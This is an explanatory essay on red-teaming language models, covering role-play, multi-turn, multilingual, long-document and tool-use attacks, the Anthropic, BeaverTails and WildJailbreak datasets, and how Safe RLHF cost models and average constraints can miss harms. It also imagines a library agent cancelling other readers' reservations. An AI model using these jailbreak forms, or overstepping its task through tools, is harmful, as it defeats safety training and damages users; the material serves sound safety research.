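# Harms that single-turn English red-teaming misses, and how later rounds found them

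## Red-teaming rounds, cost models and what counts as a missed harm

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, some of which contains material that developers don't want a chat assistant to repeat, such as abuse, private details or instructions for crimes. Developers therefore train the model further before releasing it, and one of their main tools is red-teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early account from the AI company Anthropic, describes red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Developers do this in rounds, because a model that has stopped failing on one set of prompts can still fail on another.

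Early red-teaming rounds were mostly short exchanges in English. Later rounds found failures in role-play, long dialogues, other languages, long documents and the use of software tools. Whether an early round could have caught one of these failures depends on what its testers typed and what happened to the answers afterwards.

### One round, from prompt to retrained model

Suppose a public library runs a chat model that answers questions about its books. The library's only rule is that the model must not give away the ending of a detective novel. Spoilers will stand in for the real harms.

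The model in training is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a method of choosing what to do next, which here means choosing words. A round starts with testers writing prompts to try to make the policy break the rule, for instance by asking who the murderer is. The policy then writes several answers to each prompt. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), who developed the *Safe RLHF* training method at Peking University, collected three to six answers per prompt and compared them in pairs, which gave 3 to 15 comparisons per prompt.

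People label the answers next. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The crowdworkers also ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can differ. For example, an answer that names the murderer and explains the clues is more helpful than a polite refusal, but more harmful under the library's rule. Ganguli and colleagues had used a simpler scheme. At every turn (one user message and the model's reply), the tester saw two candidate answers and picked the more harmful one.

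During training, a policy writes far more answers than people could read, so developers train other models to predict how people would label them. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score how helpful an answer is, and a cost model learns from the harm labels to score how harmful it is. In the Peking method, a cost score above zero means the answer is harmful. Some developers train a second reward model for safety instead of a cost model.

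The policy then goes back into training, where it writes new answers and the reward and cost models score them. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward while trying to keep the average cost under a limit. Nobody reads these answers during training. If the cost model scores a spoiler below zero, the algorithm treats it as harmless.

The next round repeats these steps with the new policy. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds. They took the first round's prompts mainly from public datasets. From the second round on, their own researchers attacked the latest policy and added prompts that exposed weaknesses absent from the original data. Newer systems automate the search. *ReSI* (2026) uses a collection of attack methods to try requests from a pool on the current model, and keeps the cases that produce an unsafe answer. *Safin-1.5* (2026) collects attacks afresh for every version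 of the model, since an update can introduce new weaknesses.

A guard classifier works outside this loop. It is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe while the system is in use, so that the operator can block the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Cost models, safety reward models and guard classifiers are all safety scorers, meaning models trained to assess harm.

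### Counting failures

The violation rate is the share of test prompts that get the model to break the developer's safety rules. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had people rate the answers and counted ratings of 1 (severe) and 2 as violations. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. If the library sends 200 prompts that try to make the model reveal a book's ending and 12 succeed, the violation rate is 6%. If it also sends 100 harmless questions, such as who wrote the book, and the model refuses 9, the false refusal rate is 9%.

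Developers need to measure both violations and wrongful refusals, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) makes this point. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed the trade-off in *ARES*, a system that red-teams a policy together with its reward model. When they left out the training examples meant to prevent needless refusals, the share of safe answers on one set of harmful requests rose from 97% to 99%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 19%.

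The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that draw the harmful answer sought. The rate depends on how successes are counted, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether they count single answers or requests with at least one success among several tries. Say the library's testers want 20 different endings, try ten times for each, and succeed exactly once for each. They can report 10% if they count answers or 100% if they count requests.

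The attack success rate also depends on who judges the answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic evaluators over the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. A human annotator had counted 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's as successful attacks. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are only a reference point. Still, we can learn very little from a gap of a few percentage points between two studies with different judges.

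### Topic and form

A harm has a topic, such as violence, privacy or self-harm, and a form of interaction through which it reaches the user. The two vary independently. The library's forbidden ending can reach the user in any of the following ways.

| Form of the interaction | How the ending comes out |
|---|---|
| One question | The user asks who the murderer is. |
| A dialogue | The user asks about one suspect at a time until a single name remains. |
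| Another language | The user asks the same question in Welsh. |
| A persona | The user has the model speak as the murderer. |
| A long document | The user pastes in the whole novel and asks about its last page. |
| A tool call | The model emails a summary of the final chapter to a reading group. |

A list of harm categories covers topics but doesn't ensure that anyone tested the different forms a request can take. Test designers have separated topic from form for some time. *HarmBench* (2024) counts 510 distinct harmful behaviours and treats rewording a request as part of the attack. Liang and colleagues build each attack by combining a topic with a persona, a goal and a tactic.

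Most of the gaps that developers found after the early rounds concerned how a request was made rather than its topic. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's red team reports that the techniques that worked against Llama 3 were largely role-play, fictional framing, gradual escalation over several turns, and mixed or less common languages, all of which can be used with almost any topic.

Tests that keep the harmful content fixed give the cleanest evidence that form matters by itself. *LongGuard* (2026) placed unsafe passages inside harmless filler and lengthened the full text from about 250 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On average across six guard classifiers, the share of unsafe passages caught fell by 41.3% when the filler was ordinary chat and by 33.0% when it was Chinese text.

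*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop that is harder to interpret. The researchers measured guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe cases a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A small guard that scored between 66 and 86 on ordinary prompts and answers scored 9.8 on agent traces, the logs of a model working through a task with tools. But those traces describe different incidents, some of which may have no counterpart in chat, so the comparison changes content as well as form. A further experiment suggests that form matters. The researchers had a model rewrite 1,000 cases from public chat-safety datasets as dialogues and agent traces, then trained the guard on the result. Its score on the agent traces rose to 66.4, although the rewriting also added ways of failing that are specific to agents, and the new training method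 accounts for part of the gain.

Some scorers do well on forms that others handle poorly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports scores on dialogues written by people of 0.695 for a small version of Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Old harms by new routes, and harms that need a setting

Every row of the table ends in a spoiler, which the library's rule already forbids. Each row after the first shows a known harm that the label scheme covers but that the user reaches through a form of interaction missing from the data. The question in Welsh is the clearest example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a real counterpart, that safety learned in English "does not readily transfer to other languages".

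Now suppose the library connects the model to its lending system. A reader asks it to tidy up the waiting list for a popular novel, and the model cancels other people's reservations. It has given away no ending, and its reply may be courteous. This is a setting-specific harm, which arises only because the model can act on the lending system. Meta encountered a real case when chat models began to run code. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the company added a "Code Interpreter Abuse" category to Llama Guard's label scheme, along with training data for it. The existing "Non-violent crimes" category already covered help with cyberattacks.

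Tool use alone doesn't determine which kind of harm occurred. The model that emails the final chapter uses a tool, but the result is still a spoiler. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard that reads only prompts, warns that a safe prompt can become unsafe when combined with tool output, retrieved documents or earlier turns. Such a combination could produce either kind of harm. The two kinds need different fixes. Labellers who read Welsh will recognise a spoiler in Welsh, but they will catch the cancelled reservations only if someone tells them that cancellations count and shows them what the model did as well as what it wrote.

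### Three ways to miss a harm

A round can miss a harm because no training prompt elicits it. If all the library's testers write in English, the policy writes no Welsh answers during the round, so the cost model has none to score, even though it might have recognised a Welsh spoiler. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only single-turn conversations, so a spoiler that takes six messages to extract falls outside all three of their rounds.

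Sometimes a prompt does elicit the harm, but the scorer rates the answer safe. Adding more prompts of the same sort won't fix this and could make it worse, because training then rewards the policy for harmful answers. Liang and colleagues sort failures into three kinds. In the first, the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a low score. In the second, the reward model gives a high score to a harmful answer that the researchers supplied but the policy would not have written. In the third and worst, the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a high score. They retrain the reward model first and then the policy. After both steps, a small policy gave safe answers to 95% of the requests in *HarmBench*, against 86% when they retrained only the policy under the old reward model. The comparison is not quite even, because retraining both used 4,000 attack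 examples and retraining the policy alone used 3,000.

Finally, the label scheme may have no category for the harm. The OpenAI moderation model that Wan and colleagues tested has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. The same gap now appears with agents. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) could not compare its guard with competitors on types of agent risk because the competitors had no matching categories.

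An answer counts as safe when none of the 14 categories applies, so a conscientious labeller marks a harmful answer as safe if its harm isn't listed, and the cost model learns to do the same. The separate ranking for harmlessness gives labellers some room to express unease about such answers. Ganguli and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving "harmful" undefined and letting testers decide, but what counted as harmful then depended on those particular testers.

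A released chat model that gives away the ending in Welsh might do so for any of these three reasons, and the only way to find out which is to run the scorer on the offending answer. Outsiders can query a finished policy or download an open guard classifier, but they can seldom run the scorer, because companies rarely publish the models they train against. Liang and colleagues observe that even researchers with full access have mostly aimed automated red-teaming at the policy, and the group's own system handles only single-turn text. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a partial exception, tests whether models can pick the better of two candidate answers or actions. One otherwise strong model scored only 37.7 out of 100 on safety, which the researchers attributed to a lack of targeted training. But that was a general-purpose model acting as judge, not a cost model built from human harm labels.

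Many claims about cost models are therefore partly inferred from guard classifiers. The inference is reasonable because both learn from labelled prompts and answers, and can be expected to do worse on forms those examples lacked. It could also mislead, since developers can retrain a cost model every round on the current policy's own answers, whereas a guard has to handle whatever users send. A few points need no inference. For example, Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on texts of at most 512 tokens, so its training data included nothing like a whole novel. For Welsh or the murderer's confession, someone would have to run the test. Their accuracy table also doesn't include results for the first round's cost model on the second round's prompts.

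## Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset and the role-play attacks it lacked

Ganguli and colleagues publicly released the attacks from their red-teaming at Anthropic, and other groups built safety data from them. Gaps in the collection could therefore affect other developers' models as well as Anthropic's.

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on an AI assistant. Most came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic gave them loose instructions to chat with the assistant and get it to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It offered a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. It also asked for four turns, and most conversations ran from one to four.

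The workers didn't know which model they were attacking. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, went to a model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) whose only safety measure was a set of sample dialogues showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ganguli and colleagues trained their safety scorer on the comparisons from those attacks, then used it to train new models by reinforcement learning. The workers also attacked the new models 7,871 times, but the researchers didn't train the scorer on those attacks.

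### How pay and instructions shaped the attacks

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, or some 600 each. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so a quick attack paid as well as a careful one. Some saved time with a template, asking for an insult that began with a given letter, then changing the letter and the group of people to insult. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low in quality and said the pay scheme encouraged them.

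Anthropic had reviewers tag 1,000 of the attacks with up to two of 20 topics to find out which harms the workers had attempted. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were rare. The instructions probably explain much of this. People told to make an assistant obnoxious will mostly try for insults, and Anthropic had also encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which would reduce attacks about child abuse or self-harm. The reviewers often chose "Other", so the 20 topics didn't cover everything the workers had thought of.

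People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated the success of each sampled attack on the five-point scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

### The gaps Anthropic reported

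Ganguli and colleagues report that they saw no attack asking for a harmful program, although their models had been trained partly on Python code. They wanted to leave room for creativity, so they chose not to tell the workers that such attacks were possible. They also doubted whether crowdworkers could judge answers about weapons or drug chemistry, and suggested bringing in specialist organisations.

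The public version also contains fewer privacy attacks than the data Anthropic studied. The researchers found a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information, but before publishing they deleted every conversation in which a filter detected something like an address or a phone number.

Anthropic's staff informally tried to break the model trained by reinforcement learning and found that they could get harmful answers by asking it to play a malevolent character. When they had it imitate 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse, it produced similar abuse. Ganguli and colleagues call these "roleplay attacks" and say that the released dataset lacks them.

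Hate speech and discrimination were among the most common topics in the scorer's training data, so role-play drew out a known kind of harm in a new way. It's less clear why training the policy against the scorer hadn't prevented this. The policy may never have written in character during training, or the scorer, which Anthropic didn't release, may have given such answers good scores.

### Why a persona can undo a refusal

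Ganguli and colleagues say that role-play attacks exploit the model's helpfulness. Most requests to play a part are harmless, such as a novelist asking for a villain or a language learner asking for an impatient waiter, so training for helpfulness rewards the model for staying in character. Training for harmlessness teaches it to refuse requests like those in the red-team data, which mostly put a harmful question to an assistant. If none of those examples involves a character, training strongly encourages the model to play the part but does little to make it stop when the part turns abusive.

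Another explanation is that the model first learns to predict text by all sorts of writers, so the polite assistant that developers train afterwards is only one of the characters it can imitate. Telling the model to play someone else may also bring out that character's manners, including a readiness to insult people. *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, a 2026 paper on defences against role-play, cites research that located personality traits as directions in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* takes this and related work as evidence that personas are a mechanism developers can control.

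In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) reported measurements that bear on both explanations. They gave the March 2023 ChatGPT model one of 90 personas through the system message, an instruction that a developer sets for the whole conversation. They asked the model to say something, usually something bad, about a country, religion, profession or other subject. Perspective, an automatic tool, scored the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score from five attempts. They also measured how often the model answered requests for toxic content.

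| Persona | Toxicity | Toxic requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople (average of 6) | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators (average of 15) | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The toxicity scores suggest that the model took on the character. Deshpande and colleagues had an earlier OpenAI model estimate how bad each persona was, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity scores. Playing a good person lowered the toxicity score.

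Playing a normal person almost tripled the share of toxic requests that the model answered, and playing a businessperson quadrupled it, though toxicity hardly changed. It seems that nearly any persona made the model refuse less often, and that the choice of persona then determined how toxic the answer was. If so, both explanations are partly right, and a developer who trains a model only against villainous personas will leave some of the weakness in place.

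Keeping the worst of five answers raises all of these scores. Perspective also scores how text is worded, so polite advice on committing fraud would score low. A persona in the system message may have more influence than one set up in the chat, where an ordinary attacker would have to put it.

### What BeaverTails kept

A group at Peking University reused Anthropic's attacks in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same project as Safe RLHF. They took more than 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's attacks and a Chinese safety collection. Because these sources contained dialogues, they kept only the first question from each, adding some context where a question was too short to make sense. The average prompt is about 14 words long. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote new answers, and crowdworkers labelled them against the 14 categories of harm that Safe RLHF also uses.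 The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts, and many of the pairs are repeats with a different labeller.

BeaverTails reduced multi-turn data to single questions. This discarded everything testers tried after seeing the first reply, such as a follow-up question or a change of approach. The library tester, for example, finds the murderer by asking about one suspect at a time. Only the question about the first suspect would survive, and a labeller would rightly call the answer harmless. BeaverTails also dropped the original replies. Ganguli and colleagues print one dialogue in which the model helps for a while, inventing facts as it goes, and only later refuses, which a single question and answer can't show.

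The released attacks already lacked role-play, so cutting the dialogues didn't remove it. If they had contained role-play, the cut would probably have removed most of it, because 14 words leave little room to introduce a character.

Ji and colleagues distrusted dialogues because many messages in them have little to do with either help or harm. They reported that, with GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on Anthropic's dialogues beat the original Alpaca on harmlessness in 66% of comparisons, against 83% for a model trained with separate reward and cost models on BeaverTails. However, a third model, trained on rankings by the group's own labellers that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, won only 69%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from keeping the two rankings apart rather than from avoiding dialogues, and developers could rank dialogues separately too.

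The cost model trained on BeaverTails distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones in 95.6% of test cases. Those cases were a held-out tenth of the same data, with the same short questions and the same model answering them. The cost model could therefore score this high and still misjudge a villain's monologue in a role-play.

### Training data from real users' attacks

Crowdworkers are paid to attack a model, but many ordinary users do it without being asked, and some of their conversations are public. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, mined these conversations for jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safety training.

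The researchers began with single-turn chats that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two large public logs. They ran the prompts on a lightly safety-trained model and kept about 16,850 that drew answers Llama Guard judged harmful. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, including tricks of genre, formatting and context. They then used GPT-4 to search the remaining prompts for these tactics and new ones. After merging duplicates, they had 5,688 distinct tactics.

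The users' prompts combined 6.26 tactics on average, compared with 1.77 in a sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's data and 2.07 in a sample of 500 from the Safe RLHF data. Some of this gap exists because the researchers kept only user prompts that got past a model. But we would still expect a ratio of more than three to one with Anthropic's data, because Mechanical Turk workers were paid less than two dollars per conversation, which is little for inventing an elaborate scenario.

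To turn the tactics into training data, the researchers had a language model rewrite plainly harmful requests using several tactics at once. They discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers. It contains plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless prompts that resemble each of these, which are included to limit false refusals.

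Training models only on plain requests made them somewhat better at resisting disguised ones, and vice versa, but training on both worked best. This is fairly direct evidence that safety training only partly carries over from one form of request to another.

Blocking one attack also leaves others that work. Against a GPT-4 model from June 2023, *WildTeaming at Scale* found at least one successful attack for 80% of a set of *HarmBench* requests, and an older automated method did so for 79%. Each method then had 30 tries per request to find one to five clearly different attacks. Averaged over those five targets, the success rate was 60% for WildTeaming and 45% for the older method. A test that stopped at the first success would have missed most of this difference between the methods.

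WildJailbreak has the same restriction as BeaverTails because its tactics come from single-turn chats. The researchers also used OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard to select the user prompts they studied, so the collection would have missed any tactic that kept either tool from detecting the harm.

### Persona tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer test results are more mixed than the 2023 ChatGPT results. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona at first answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless requests. Over a long dialogue, they refused harmful requests more often, approaching the refusal rate of the models without a persona. In conversations that centred on the persona, they also refused more and more harmless questions.

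Gradual escalation works by weakening a model's safeguards over several turns, but these persona models were most vulnerable at the start of a conversation. A tester who waits until the tenth message to ask the harmful question could therefore miss the failure.

*Persistent Personas?* also found that personas led models to answer more unsafe questions in every category except discrimination. The exception is notable because Deshpande and colleagues had provoked hostile remarks about groups of people. Developers may have trained hardest against that failure because it had received the most attention, but this is only a guess, since the two experiments used different models and measures.

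*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that villainous personas raised harmful outputs by 62%, while *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) argues that language models fail at playing villains. Both could be true, because a model may write a weak, overly considerate villain in a story and still answer a dangerous question when asked to reply as a villain.

Companies that offer chat characters can create a persona with a prompt or by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the character. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 in which this kind of fine-tuning weakened safety for some personas and scenarios. A developer who tests only prompted characters would miss this effect. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) argues more generally that a single method of safety testing is incomplete for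 models with personas.

*Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) has a good design for measuring the persona's effect. The test supplies the persona and the harmful question separately, so researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. A judge model then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was a refusal, and whether the answer was harmful. The last two need separate labels because a model can fail to refuse and still write something innocuous, as ChatGPT often did when playing a businessperson.

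The same paper proposes training a model against automatically generated attacks until its safety no longer depends on the persona. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* proposes using role-play defensively, by training a safe character into the model so that it has a role of its own to fall back on. Merely prompting a model to be good lowered toxicity from 0.11 to 0.06 in the 2023 experiment, but an attacker's persona would presumably replace the good one. Both proposals are meant to change how the model responds to characters in general, whereas adding role-play prompts to a red-team dataset teaches it about the characters that testers thought of.

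### Who writes red-team data now

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). All of them had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search for prompts that make a model fail. Nineteen worked on single-turn prompts, whereas Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers for four turns in 2022.

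Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets. One did so to allow a fair comparison with earlier publications that had used the same data. This is sensible for any single paper, but it carries old gaps into new work, because people who reuse a dataset tend to adopt its categories of harm. A practitioner who had worked with BeaverTails complained that most of its prompts reworded the same harmful actions. The template attacks in Anthropic's data may have contributed to this repetition.

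People can also easily lose track of where the data came from. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list BeaverTails as based on OpenAI jailbreak prompts and community red-teaming, but Ji and colleagues name Anthropic's attacks as a source. If researchers who study these datasets can get this wrong, someone who downloads one for a quick benchmark is unlikely to know that its questions were originally the first turns of longer conversations.

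Ganguli and colleagues had hoped to involve outside specialists. None of the 22 practitioners had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science, although several said they needed help judging harm. One pointed out that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making a poison gas were accurate.

The interviews provide much less evidence about AI companies. The researchers recruited people through public datasets and papers, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited took part. Company red teams may well employ more specialists and test more dialogues, but *WildTeaming at Scale* observed in 2024 that the developers of leading models kept their safety training data private even when they released the models.

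## Safe RLHF: the gaps found after its first round, and how a cost model can miss them

The first round of Safe RLHF drew on Anthropic's attacks, which did not include role-play, and role-play was among the attacks that elicited harmful responses from the resulting policy. Dai and colleagues published their data, training code and examples of the failures, so outsiders can follow this project more closely than most. They started from Alpaca-7B and named the policies from the three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

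### What the cost model learns

The cost model began as LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. Dai and colleagues replaced its last layer, which predicts words, with one that gives a single number for a prompt and its answer. They trained it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with the crowdworkers' harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, uses both:

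loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

C is the cost score, and the labels s₁ and s₂ are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. The comparison term is small when the more harmful answer scores well above the other. The two label terms are small when harmful answers score above zero and safe ones score below it.

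Suppose the library's cost model scores a spoiler +2 and a refusal −3, which gives a loss of 0.18. If it scores the spoiler −2 instead, the two answers are still in the right order, but the loss rises to 2.49, mostly because the spoiler's score is on the wrong side of zero. The labels therefore determine where zero lies, and the comparisons order the answers on either side of it.

Dai and colleagues also tried a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost signal, but it made the policy harmless much less efficiently. Comparisons alone would not be enough either, because they rank answers but don't establish the score at which harm begins.

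The 14 harm categories behind the labels are:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs and weapons
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
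- child abuse

All 14 harm categories are topics. They affect the cost model only through the safe or harmful label, so the single number it outputs doesn't show which category an answer falls into. Its training texts are limited to 512 tokens, which is somewhat under 400 words of English for the prompt and answer together.

Dai and colleagues first defined their safety goal as every answer having a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer a policy might write, so they instead required the average cost of the policy's answers to the training prompts to stay at or below a threshold. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

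### The attacks that worked on the first two policies

Dai and colleagues sorted the successful attacks from before rounds two and three into four classes.

Safe RLHF uses the term "partial harmfulness" for answers that refuse a request but still do harm. Beaver-v1, for instance, declined a question about weapons for a murder and then discussed suitable ones. Scenario assumptions put the model in a role or an imagined situation. When a researcher asked Beaver-v1 to suppose it held a bigot's view of a religious group, it argued for that view at length.

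Contradictory analysis prompts ask only for the benefits of something harmful. Beaver-v2 listed advantages of restricting access to education, although asking directly whether this was beneficial would have produced a negative answer. The last class, complex text command embedding, covers prompts that dictate the wording of the answer or place a harmful instruction among several others. In one example, a direct request for a judgement based on race produced no harmful answer, but Beaver-v1 made the judgement when the researchers asked for it as a computer program. Anthropic's crowdworkers had not asked for harmful programs.

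Violence, discrimination and hate speech were already among the 14 categories, so most of these failures were known harms produced in new ways. All the attacks were single-turn, and Dai and colleagues name multi-turn dialogue as future work. They don't report how often each class of attack succeeded, so we can't tell which weakness was the most serious.

Safe RLHF describes partial harmfulness as an intermediate state in making a model both more helpful and more harmless, and attributes the other three classes to language models' tendency to follow instructions. Ganguli and colleagues had explained role-play attacks in much the same way. Beaver-v3 refused all the printed examples, including the question about education, which a student preparing for a debate might reasonably ask, so the fix may also have made the model refuse some harmless questions.

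The examples show that Beaver-v1 failed, but the paper doesn't report how the first cost model would have scored its answers. Beaver-v1 may never have written a bigot's speech during training. It may have written some that received high costs, while the average cost stayed within the training limit. Or the cost model may have scored the speeches as safe.

The cost model seems most likely to miss harm in answers that are only partly harmful. It gives each answer a single score, and it would have learned from the first round's data that answers worded like refusals are usually safe. It could therefore score a harmful passage too low when refusal wording surrounds it. This is a guess, but anyone with the cost model could check it by scoring the same passage with and without that wording.

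### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose the library trains its model with the paper's later threshold of −3. In 95% of the training prompts, readers ask outright for an ending. The model refuses, and the cost model scores each refusal −5. In the other 5%, readers try a new approach and ask the model to speak as the murderer. It confesses, and the cost model scores each confession +4. The average is 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 4 = −4.55, which is below −3, so the constraint holds even though the model gives away the ending every time someone asks in the new way.

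The algorithm now lowers the penalty weight, which sets how many points of reward make up for one point of cost. In Safe RLHF's second round the weight started at 0.5, and one update with that round's settings would lower it to about 0.485. The confessions still count against the policy, but a little less after each update. The average cost wouldn't violate the constraint until confessions made up more than 22% of the answers, or 56% under the first round's threshold of 0.

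Dai and colleagues wanted the weight on cost to fall once the average cost met the constraint, so that training wouldn't sacrifice helpfulness for safety the policy already had. But a low average cost can mean either that all the answers are safe or that many very safe answers offset some harmful ones.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They began one experiment with a model whose average cost already met the limit, even though the cost model scored nearly half of its answers as unsafe. More training under the average constraint didn't make it safer.

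To fix this, Peng and colleagues count only costs above zero, so that safe answers can't make up for harmful ones. In the library's case, the refusals would add nothing and the confessions would add 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the penalty weight would rise for as long as the confessions continued. In their experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe answers where the average constraint had not.

Other researchers have changed the constraint in different ways. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) penalises only violations, as Peng and colleagues do, but applies the penalty to the average cost. The penalty is zero whenever that average meets the limit, so it wouldn't penalise the library's confessions.

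All of these methods need the scores to be right. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives each confession −2.

| Score given to a confession | Average cost | Reward a confession needs over a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| +4 (right) | −4.55 | 4.5 points |
| −2 (wrong) | −4.85 | 1.5 points |

The last column uses a penalty weight of 0.5 and ignores other parts of the training. If the reward model scores a confession two points above a refusal, training favours the refusal under the right cost and the confession under the wrong one. Sampling more confessions wouldn't help, since the cost model would score each one as safe. Even if every prompt asked for a confession and got one, the average cost would be −2, which would break the threshold of −3 but satisfy the first round's threshold of 0.

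Peng and colleagues' method would handle this mistake worse. It splits answers at a cost of zero and trains those below zero only for helpfulness, so the confession would lose even the small disadvantage it has under Safe RLHF. The method fixes the averaging but depends more on the scorer getting the sign of the cost right.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned simulation of their surroundings, distinguishes hazards that the cost leaves out from hazards that it scores too low. The reservations that the library's model cancelled are an example of the first kind, and the confession scored at −2 is an example of the second. The survey warns that in either case the system can satisfy its cost limit while doing harm.

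### What the accuracy figures cover

Dai and colleagues report how often each round's cost model agreed with the crowdworkers. They also trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds and used it for evaluation, but not for training the policies.

| Cost model | Safe or harmful | Which answer is more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95.62% | 74.47% |
| Round 2 | 84.54% | 76.07% |
| Round 3 | 85.88% | 74.17% |
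| Unified | 85.83% | 70.44% |

Each round had its own cost model and its own data, so the 11-point drop after the first round was not caused by the first cost model failing on new prompts. Ji and colleagues report the same figure for BeaverTails, so the first round's 95.62% very probably comes from the same held-out tenth of that dataset.

The later data may have been harder to judge. Alpaca often gave obviously harmful answers to plain questions, whereas later data included answers that partly refused but still contained harmful content, and prompts written to get past the previous policy. The researchers also added a training term in rounds two and three that discourages extreme scores. We can't tell from the table whether the first cost model would have matched its successor's 84.54% on the second round's prompts or fallen far short.

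Someone could test whether the first cost model missed these harms by running it on Beaver-v1's answers to the red-team prompts and comparing its scores with the crowdworkers' labels. The data are public, and the project has released a cost model labelled version 1.0. If the harmful answers scored above zero, the training prompts or the average would be the more likely cause.

Agreement with crowdworkers is also a limited standard. The workers agreed with each other on harmlessness rankings only 66.53% of the time, so a ranking accuracy of 74% to 76% isn't obviously poor. Accuracy on the safe-or-harmful labels matters more for missed harms. Even with data from every round, the unified model got about one label in seven wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate missed harms from false alarms.

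### From 53% harmful answers to 2%

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the project's test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Because people gave the labels, errors in the cost model alone couldn't have produced the difference. Human evaluators also found Beaver-v3 more helpful than Alpaca, so its lower rate can't have come from refusing everything.

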